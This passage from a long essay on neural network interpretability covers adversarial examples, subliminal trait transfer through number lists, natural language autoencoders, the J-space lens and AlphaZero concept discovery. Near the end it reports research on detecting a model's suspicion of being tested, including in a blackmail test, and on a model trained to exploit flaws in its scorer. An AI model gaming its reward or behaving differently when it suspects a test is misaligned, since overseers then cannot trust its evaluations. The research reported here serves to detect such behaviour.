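Sutter and colleagues showed that maps of this kind can be learned in practice. On the task with two pairs, flexible maps matched an untrained network to the algorithm in more than 80% of swaps. They then tested Pythia models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm for this task used the order of the names. Flexible maps matched it perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The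 largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training. A rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

Philosophers have had a version of this dispute since Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects carry out almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that a flexible map between a network and an algorithm can show that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because someone can use the map to control the output. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases, which not every such map does.

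For example, a child who solves the task with shapes and faces by following the three steps should also solve it with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. Failure would suggest that the algorithm did not describe their ability. A match supports such predictions only if the map uses parts that the network itself uses when it handles new inputs. This is one reason to prefer simple maps such as rotations.

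Sutter and colleagues' own results support testing on new kinds of cases. Their flexible maps worked on unseen sentences with names from the training data but failed on sentences with new names. Testing only on more sentences with familiar names would have missed this failure.

However, restricting the map can hide information that a network does store. Some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, store a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation and its position in the activation's size. A method that looks only for a separate direction for each position would miss this. Restricting the map to rotations is also an incomplete safeguard, because some rotations scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should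 be.

### Better evidence than a label

How strongly a label suggests that a part has content depends on how often parts without content also get labels. Suppose 80% of parts with content get a good label, but so do 75% of parts without it. If a part had a 50% chance of having content beforehand, finding a good label raises that chance only to 52%, and failing to find one lowers it only to 44%. So if a labelling method gives similar results on trained and random networks, neither its successes nor its failures are strong evidence about whether a part has content.

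Several checks provide stronger evidence:

| Check | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the same method to an untrained network | The score comes from the text or the architecture | A trained network may use simple information that an untrained one merely preserves |
| Retrain the tool and vary its size | The feature is one of several possible cuts | Real content may return as a group of dimensions, not as the same feature |
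| Change the feature and measure the effect | Later computation does not depend on it | Other parts may compensate, or a large change may push the network into an unnatural state |
| Make predictions on new kinds of input | The explanation fits only the original data | A false description can sometimes predict activations well |

The first three checks also work on parts that nobody can describe. If such a part is absent from untrained networks, reappears when the tool is retrained, and has a consistent effect on the output, it is probably meaningful.

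## Can patterns that mean nothing to people carry information for a network?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed a photo of a panda too little for people to notice, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. On its own, the change looks like random noise. A 2019 experiment suggested that such noise contains patterns that help networks classify ordinary photos, although many researchers had taken these errors for flaws in the network.

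### Training on wrong labels

For this experiment, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Train a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes.
2. Pick a target class for each training photo, and alter the photo imperceptibly until the network assigns it to that class.
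3. Relabel the altered photo with the target class.
4. Train a new network on the altered photos and their new labels only.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photos with the correct labels.

They picked the target classes at random or by a fixed rule, and repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger photo collection. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary photos.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
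|---|---|---|
| Original photos and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, target classes set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, but a network that learned from the visible shapes would score close to zero because the training labels follow a fixed rule. If the rule changes "cat" to "deer", all the training photos labelled "deer" show cats, so that network would call cats deer in the final test. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned a good deal from changes that nobody can see.

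A pattern can be too faint for people to see and still predict well what a photo shows. Suppose a photo consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and each number is on average 0.01 above some midpoint in photos of cats and 0.01 below it in photos of dogs. If each number also varies randomly by about 0.2, any single number identifies the animal only 52% of the time. If the numbers vary independently, averaging all 3,072 reduces the variation to about 0.004, and the average identifies the animal 99.7% of the time. Lowering every number by 0.02 would then make any network that relies on the average classify a cat as a dog, although people would hardly notice the change. Neighbouring points in real photos do not vary independently, so real patterns of this kind are more complicated.

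Ilyas and colleagues call such a pattern a useful, non-robust feature. They use "feature" for a pattern in the data, not a part of the network, and define it as any function f that turns an image x into a number and averages zero over all images. If the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, f is useful when the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is non-robust when small changes to the images, each chosen to lower y × f(x) as much as possible, can make that average negative. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor tails and ears over faint patterns that predict the class equally well.

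This account would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, because networks that learn from similar photos should pick up similar faint patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule photos, the designs that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by the original network's adversarial examples. Freiesleben counts the work as evidence that networks learn concepts people do not use, such as certain textures that predict the class.

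### What the new network learned from

Some of the random-label result could come from visible content. Goh (2019) points out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that pushing a photo towards a class can also slightly strengthen robust patterns, the ones that small changes cannot reverse. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only robust patterns. It reached 23.5% on ordinary photos after training on the random-label set, but only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule set. The 43.7% from the fixed-rule set is therefore better evidence for invisible patterns than the 63.3% from the random-label set, although it is lower.

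Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations are not needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to label its own training photos and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered photos with their wrong labels still classified 49.7% of test photos correctly. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled photos of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on these photos and labels then recognised 91% of handwritten digits.

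Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly copies the old one. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that something like this happens, but argue that copying helps only if the old network relied on patterns that help classify real images. For instance, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on that mistake also learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs.

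Some adversarial examples teach a new network nothing useful. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered photos to fool one network but not ten others trained from different random starts. The changes fooled the original network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time, while standard adversarial examples fooled the new one 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these changes, the new network got 2.5% of ordinary photos right. It gave 75.9% of them the label that the rule would assign, so it had learned from the visible shapes. As in the earlier experiment, the original network would have given every training photo its assigned label, which suggests that copying alone cannot explain the earlier result. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples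 exploit useful patterns.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, replicated the relabelling experiment and then examined how common the bugs are. They trained four more copies of a classifier from new random starts and checked whether each adversarial example also changed the copies' output. The smallest alterations often exploited quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly exploited patterns that the copies shared.

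They also mirrored, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered photos. Standard adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time. Examples designed to fool only one network kept theirs 4% of the time, and the network returned to the correct answer in 86% of cases. The shared patterns are therefore fragile against a deliberate attack but survive many ordinary edits. Crawford and colleagues think most cases lie between a pure bug and a pure pattern.

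Other results limit what the shared patterns can explain. Ilyas and colleagues had also rebuilt the training photos to contain only what an attack-resistant network uses, and reported that ordinary training on them produced a fairly resistant network. When Crawford and colleagues tried this, their network classified only 2.0% of photos correctly under one standard attack, compared with 61.6% for a network trained to resist attacks. Removing non-robust features from the data in this way does not remove most of the vulnerability, and Crawford and colleagues found that some of these features were still in the rebuilt photos.

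It is also unclear how informative the patterns are outside the task that revealed them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one set of photos with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set by four methods, three of which, such as filling in hidden patches of an image, need no labels. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the robust set reached at least 79% of the accuracy of those trained on ordinary photos, whichever method was used. For the non-robust set, the figure fell to 31% with the worst method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. They had extracted these features from networks trained with labels, which may have favoured training with labels, but the robust features came from such networks too and still worked well with the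 other methods.

The central result still holds. Patterns that people cannot see, and would not recognise as patterns if they could, helped a new network classify ordinary photos.

### Small pushes on many features

Superposition may explain why adversarial changes look like noise. Suppose the direction of one feature inside a network overlaps slightly with the directions of a hundred others, with a dot product of 0.1 for each. Strengthening each of the hundred by 0.05 raises the reading for the first feature by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, even if the image contains nothing that should activate it. Ordinary images activate few of the hundred together, but an attacker can activate them all at once.

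Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy models that store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. They could measure superposition only indirectly in the image classifier ResNet18. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which is consistent with less superposition, but other differences between the networks might also explain it.

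Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. On their account, the relabelling experiment worked because the alterations contain traces of many features useful for classifying photos, and a new network can learn from those traces.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though other causes exist. They trained small networks that had to represent many classes in few dimensions, and predicted the best attack from the overlaps between the classes' directions. Attacks found by ordinary search pointed in almost the same direction as the predicted ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 or more. The share of attacks that also worked on another, separately trained network rose from 5% to 98% as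 the networks' arrangements of directions became more similar. Shi and colleagues caution that a formula for the attack does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

If the superposition account is right, an adversarial pattern could be a blend of many features, some as ordinary as fur or wheels, rather than a single strange concept. People would fail to read it because it changes each of them slightly. Under the four verdicts, such a pattern would count as wrongly cut. How far this applies to real classifiers depends on how much superposition they contain, which Cammarata and others dispute.

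### Signal, noise or artefact

Debates about adversarial examples have tended to treat the patterns either as noise or as real properties of the things in the photos. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) adds a third option, that the patterns may be artefacts, which are reproducible patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, contains reliable information about where the light came from, but its shape depends on the lens as much as on the light.

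A closer parallel comes from Fourier series, which build up a signal from waves. When the signal jumps from one level to another, the sum of any finite number of waves overshoots beside the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, but it is misleading about how high the signal goes. Buckner notes that in a recording of a heartbeat, the overshoot could help a doctor separate the phases of the beat, but anyone who used its height to calibrate a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

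A pattern is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many animals have four types of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three, and a bird's plumage that looks uniformly dark to a person may have real and striking contrasts. To tell whether a pattern is an artefact, Buckner proposes checking whether very different methods find it, and whether changing it changes anything else in the world. He illustrates the second check with his migraine auras, jagged disturbances that spread across the visual field. Flickering sunlight in a forest in Germany reliably gave him one, so during his time there an aura predicted that he was cycling through that forest, but medicine that stopped the aura would not have changed the trees.

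The evidence so far does not show which non-robust features are artefacts. Networks of different designs learn from them, which is evidence that they are not a quirk of one design. But those networks all learned from labelled photos, and Li and colleagues found that the features are much less useful under other training methods. An artefact can still pass the working test of content, because it can track the class of a photo and the network can rely on it. Whether a feature is an artefact matters most to scientists who want to use a network to learn about the world, such as how proteins fold, because they need to know whether a useful pattern is a property of the proteins or of the way the network processes them.

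### Information that depends on the reader

Text that people cannot understand can also influence a network. An automated search can turn an ordinary prompt into a string that looks like gibberish but makes a language model respond in much the same way. Melamed and colleagues reported in *Prompts have evil twins* that such strings often work on other models, so the effect is not always specific to the model used in the search.

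Rakotonirina and colleagues found in *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) that the last token in these strings is often intelligible and strongly affects the response. Some of the other tokens are keywords loosely related to the topic, and many of the rest are filler that can be deleted or replaced with unrelated words. People found these prompts hard to understand partly because they expected grammar, which the models did not need.

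Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case in which the information is useful only to certain networks. They gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything related to the trait from the lists, then trained a second model on them. The second model also came to favour owls if both models had started from the same weights, but the effect generally disappeared if their starting weights differed.

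Cloud and colleagues proved that when two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs, on any data, cannot move it further from the other overall if the training step is small enough. The lists reflect small differences in the first model's weights, and imitating them pushes the second model's weights in a similar direction, so the lists need not contain a hidden code for owls. In a model with different starting weights, the same changes have different effects.

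Wallace's clothing labels depended less on the model being trained, since a network with new random weights could learn digits from them. What the lists of numbers mean depends on which model is trained on them. Someone could examine every number and correctly conclude that none refers to owls, yet a suitable model trained on them would still pick up the preference. People can understand how this happens, even though they cannot read the preference in the numbers.

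### Patterns that doctors had missed

People can sometimes make more sense of these patterns than it seems. Buckner describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which participants looked at adversarial images and guessed how a computer would label them. Their accuracy was well above chance for most of the images. In medicine, researchers have also worked out some of what networks detect.

Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do by eye. For chest X-rays, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Body mass index, recorded diseases and breast density did not explain the networks' success, since each predicted race far less well than the images did. Bone density did not explain it either, since hiding differences in it had little effect. The networks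 could still predict race after filtering had made the X-rays unrecognisable to people.

Lotter (2024) showed that the way hospitals take and process X-rays, including the field of view and the contrast settings, influences the networks' predictions of race. To that extent, the pattern is an artefact in Buckner's sense, because it is predictive but comes partly from the imaging rather than the patient's body. These settings do not explain everything the networks detect, and the remaining signal may combine many small differences.

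The explanation is clearer for photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell men's retinas from women's, and it scored 0.97 on the same scale, although eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained this information. Heat maps showed that the network relied on the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, but they did not show which differences in those parts mattered.

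Delavari and colleagues (2023) used similar maps from another network to list 14 possible differences between the sexes, then tested them on photographs the network had not been trained on. Five held up in two separate tests. In men, for example, the visible blood vessels were longer in total and had more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker. Ophthalmologists could then learn to use these differences themselves.

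In 2018 people could not interpret the retinal pattern, but it would have been wrong to call it meaningless or beyond human understanding. At least part of it turned out to consist of lengths, branches and shades that people can measure. The five differences may not account for all of the network's accuracy, so the network could also be using something nobody has described yet.

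## How much of what a language model represents can be put into words?

Five years passed between the first network that could tell men's retinas from women's and a tested description of some of the differences. Language models already produce words, so researchers have tried using them to describe activations directly. The researchers can then test a description by trying to rebuild the activation from it.

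### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to do this together. Both start as copies of the target, the model under study. Training repeats four steps:

1. Record the target's residual stream h at one position in a text, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers, and scale it to length 1.
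2. Insert h into the prompt of the first model, the verbalizer, in place of one token's embedding. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give the description, but not the original text, to the second model, the reconstructor, which turns it into a new list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error |h − ĥ|², and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

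The score is the variance explained,

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the descriptions bring it down to 0.15, they explain 70% of the variance.

An unprepared verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. After this preparation, the rebuilt activations explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the originals. Training on the rebuilding error raised the figure to 0.6 to 0.8.

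### The missing 20% to 40%

Some of the unexplained variance is due to unfinished training, since the variance explained was still rising slowly with more training. Some may be noise that the target model doesn't use later. Some may be detail that doesn't fit in 500 tokens, such as the exact strengths of hundreds of weak associations. The rest could be distinctions that the target model uses but that can't be put into words.

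Unlike the score, experiments could distinguish these possibilities. Removing noise should not affect the target's output. Longer descriptions should recover missing detail, but not content that cannot be put into words.

Variance is also a poor measure of importance. Suppose an activation is the sum of two independent parts with variances of 99 and 1. A description that captures only the larger part explains 99% of the variance, even if the smaller part determines whether the target model answers yes or no.

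### False descriptions that still work

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the target was reading. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about its themes, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about finer details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle the passage does not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes.

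False statements can survive training because it rewards the two models for agreeing on a code, whether or not the code is true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "dogs" for every text about baking and "baking" for every text about dogs. If the reconstructor learned the opposite swap, it would rebuild the activations just as well. More generally, let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and π any reversible way of exchanging one description for another. Then

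R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),

so the error is the same however misleading the exchanged descriptions are.

An experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-7B tested how much this matters. The experimenters trained one system in the usual way. For another, they asked Claude to make every statement in the starting summaries false. Claude then judged the statements each system produced for 1,000 new texts, counting a statement as plausible if it was true of the text.

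| Starting summaries | Variance explained before and after training on the rebuilding error | Plausible statements before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 to 0.70 | 21% to 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 to 0.68 | 0.08% to 0.7% |

The second system rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. Even the ordinary system's statements became less truthful as its reconstructions improved.

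The system could have done this without inventing an elaborate code. The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a fairly good reconstruction. A system trained only on the part of each summary about the last token reached 0.67. The false statements may also have been related to the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn to use. Qwen2.5-7B is small, and its ordinary descriptions were much less accurate than those for Claude Opus 4.6, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

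Training removed words that carried no information. When the experimenters added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every starting summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. The reconstruction error penalises useless words, but not false words that help the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. None of these changes greatly reduced the variance explained, so the information was not hidden in the exact wording. But this test would not detect the swap of dogs and baking, because a paraphrase of a false statement keeps its false meaning.

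Editing a description is a better test of what its words mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead. If the description had used "rabbit" and "mouse" to stand for unrelated things, the edit should have pushed the model towards something else.

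Replacing the model's whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme. The reconstruction may have lost something the model needed, or the plan may have depended more on another layer.

### Words that a model is ready to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for estimating which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. The method does not require training a second model to describe the activations. Shone and Dunlap used it to read the outputs of neurons.

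The lens is built from Jacobians, the tables of slopes that Shabalin and Piotrowski used to compare transcoders with layers. For layer ℓ, it uses the matrix

J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The slopes run from layer ℓ at position t to the final residual stream at position t′, and the average covers 1,000 texts and every position t′ from t onwards. Multiplying J_ℓ by an activation estimates its typical effect on the final layer, and the model's own output step turns the result into a score for every token:

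scores = W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ).

Here norm is a rescaling, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to choose its next token. In any single text, the slopes depend on what the model does with the activation in that text. Averaging picks out the words the activation tends to promote, even if the model never produces them in this text.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the model's middle layers, one of the highest-scoring words was "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time.

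The lens can also show the intermediate results of a longer calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The number 21 rose to the top of the readout first, then 42 and finally 49, which is the order you would get them in when working out the sum by hand.

Gurnee and colleagues cannot make sense of some readouts, especially those from the first third of the layers. They do not know whether these are noise, concepts that have no single-token name, or content they failed to recognise.

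### Most of the activation lies outside the J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction under the lens. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough token directions could match any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only sums of a few directions, typically no more than 25, with no negative weights. They call the set of these sums the J-space. In the layers they tested, the J-space part of an activation explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

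This small part has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split the activation pattern for a concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounts for about 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of an item in some category and name it. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another item, the new item appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the rest instead, this happened in only 5% of trials, even though they had scaled both changes to the same size.

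The other 90% or more may still be possible to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features have directions aligned with the J-space. The others mostly track grammar and other routine properties of the text, many of which people can easily name.

Line length is one example. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in roughly the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. Claude used the count both times, but it entered the J-space only when Claude had to report it.

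The 10% figure also depends on the vocabulary. The model splits "photosynthesis" into several tokens, so the lens has no direction for the whole word and shows only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues developed an extension that reads whole phrases. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it explained 31% of the variance, but they had first rescaled the activations to even out their directions, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 10%. The phrases did reveal more specific content, including the nature of a bug in a piece of code.

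In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and their colleagues discuss how far the J-space resembles the human mind. The theory that inspired the J-space work, which Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop, holds that the brain does most of its processing unconsciously and makes a small selection of information available for speech and reasoning. They point out that people parse sentences and keep their balance without being aware of how they do it.

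Dehaene and Naccache also mention earlier evidence that a language model's account of how it adds numbers has little to do with how it adds them. Researchers have nevertheless described parts of that process in terms of helices and rules of thumb. A model's reports about itself are therefore a poor guide to what people can learn to describe.

Neel Nanda, who contributed to the same commentary, reproduced the main findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda thinks the J-space approximates a model's working memory, and expects that memory to include concepts that match no token. For instance, a model that splits numbers into digits may still have a single direction that represents twenty-two.

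### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active token directions at every position, across a band of layers, to find out what the rest of the activation can do. They kept the directions for any tokens the model was about to produce, so that the test would affect its internal reasoning more than its choice of words.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently after the removal. Even when the removal covered the widest band of layers, the model did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, classifying sentiment and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, and its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it could write out its steps.

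Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) overstates this experiment by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely. About 25 token directions are typically active at once, and the researchers removed ten, in only some of the layers. The model may have used some of what remained of the J-space for the tasks it could still do.

Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem with a more targeted experiment. They showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Some part of the activation outside the "Spanish" direction must have encoded the language, even though people have a word for it.

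### The error of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders also leave a remainder, which is the part of an activation that a short list of learned features fails to reconstruct. Its size doesn't depend on whether anyone can name those features, so it doesn't measure what words can express. In the autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, the remainder was about 11% or 17% of the variance, depending on the design.

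This error can be partly predicted from the activation, so it is not pure noise. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a simple linear formula predicts about half of the error itself and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders mostly made large errors on the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

A predictable error can have a dull explanation. Take a single feature that is either off or on at strength 1, and an autoencoder that penalises total feature strength. When the feature is on, the autoencoder chooses the strength f that minimises

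(1 − f)² + λf,

which is f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, it rebuilds the feature at 0.9, so the error is always a tenth of the activation. This part of the error is perfectly predictable and contains nothing new.

A missing feature can also make the error predictable. If the dictionary has no entry for a direction that barely overlaps with the others, that direction becomes part of the error, and a linear formula can recover it. A larger dictionary might learn that direction.

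The half of the error that the linear formula could not predict seemed to contain fewer missing features. It still accounted for a proportionate share of the drop in performance when Engels and colleagues put the autoencoder's reconstructions back into the model. The autoencoder may have introduced some of this error itself, so the drop does not prove that the model uses concepts the dictionary could not express.

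### Explaining one opaque model with another

Some critics call natural language autoencoders "uninterpretable interpretability", because they explain one model that nobody fully understands with two more. A linear probe can mislead, but it cannot make up a story the way a verbalizer can, by adding information that was never in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given statement. These critics think people should trust a tool less the more complicated it is, especially when they cannot independently check its answers.

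The usual reply is that people can test a prediction without understanding the system that produced it. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian, and the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English whose replies had been left untranslated. They searched the data and found such examples, which were evidence for their suspicion regardless of how the verbalizer worked.

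Conclusions drawn with simple tools also need testing. A researcher who directly read the weights of a small transformer concluded that it had learned to match brackets. But a few test sentences showed that the model attended to the most recent bracket without tracking how deeply the brackets were nested.

The reply is weaker when nobody can observe the answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions at least changed in the expected direction. They looked for mentions of testing in descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript. Such mentions appeared in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, but in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 sets of tests. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting test prompts to seem more realistic either lowered the rate of these mentions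 or left it unchanged.

Such checks can support what a description mentions, but they reveal little about what it leaves out. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, its written output mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions did. The descriptions did not mention these suspicions even at tokens right next to where the model wrote them. Descriptions can also leave out something important depending on which layer they come from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle mentioned those flaws, but descriptions from two thirds of the way through the model did not.

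## Can people learn concepts that a machine found first?

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in existing words. If a network relies on a distinction that has no name, people may have to learn it from examples instead, the way chess players learn patterns by solving puzzles.

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) uses this picture to argue that interpretability is a communication problem. The overlap contains the concepts that people and machines share, although Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect even these to differ on close inspection. M − H, the part of the machine circle outside the human one, contains the concepts that are unfamiliar to people, including any that people could never learn.

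### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

The program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and became stronger than any person. Much of what it learned is familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed in 2022 that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from its activations.

The overlap between human and machine concepts may shrink deeper in a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts, or they may have dropped information that is no longer needed to choose a move.

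Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unfamiliar concepts and tried to teach them to people. They represented each concept as a direction v in the network's activations and used AlphaZero's search to find these directions without human labels. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations at step t of the continuation it prefers, and z⁻ₜ those at the same step of a clearly worse one. If AlphaZero prefers the first because it contains more of some concept, then

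v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Schut and colleagues looked for the v that satisfies many such conditions with the smallest sum of absolute values, |v₁| + |v₂| + …. Minimizing this sum keeps most entries of v at zero. Setting every entry to zero would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version must require the left side to exceed the right by some margin.

Suppose each activation list has three numbers. Subtracting the worse line's list from the preferred line's gives (0, 2, −5) in one comparison and (0, 2, 4) in another. The preferred line's second number is higher both times, but its third is lower in the first comparison and higher in the second. With a margin of 1, the smallest solution is v = (0, 0.5, 0).

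To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, researchers used positions where two versions of it disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% of the points against the other. Two filters then reduced the list of candidate concepts.

The first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving a given concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

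The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild v from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games).

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. But the filter tests whether an idea is typical of human games, and people may know ideas they rarely play.

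### Four grandmasters

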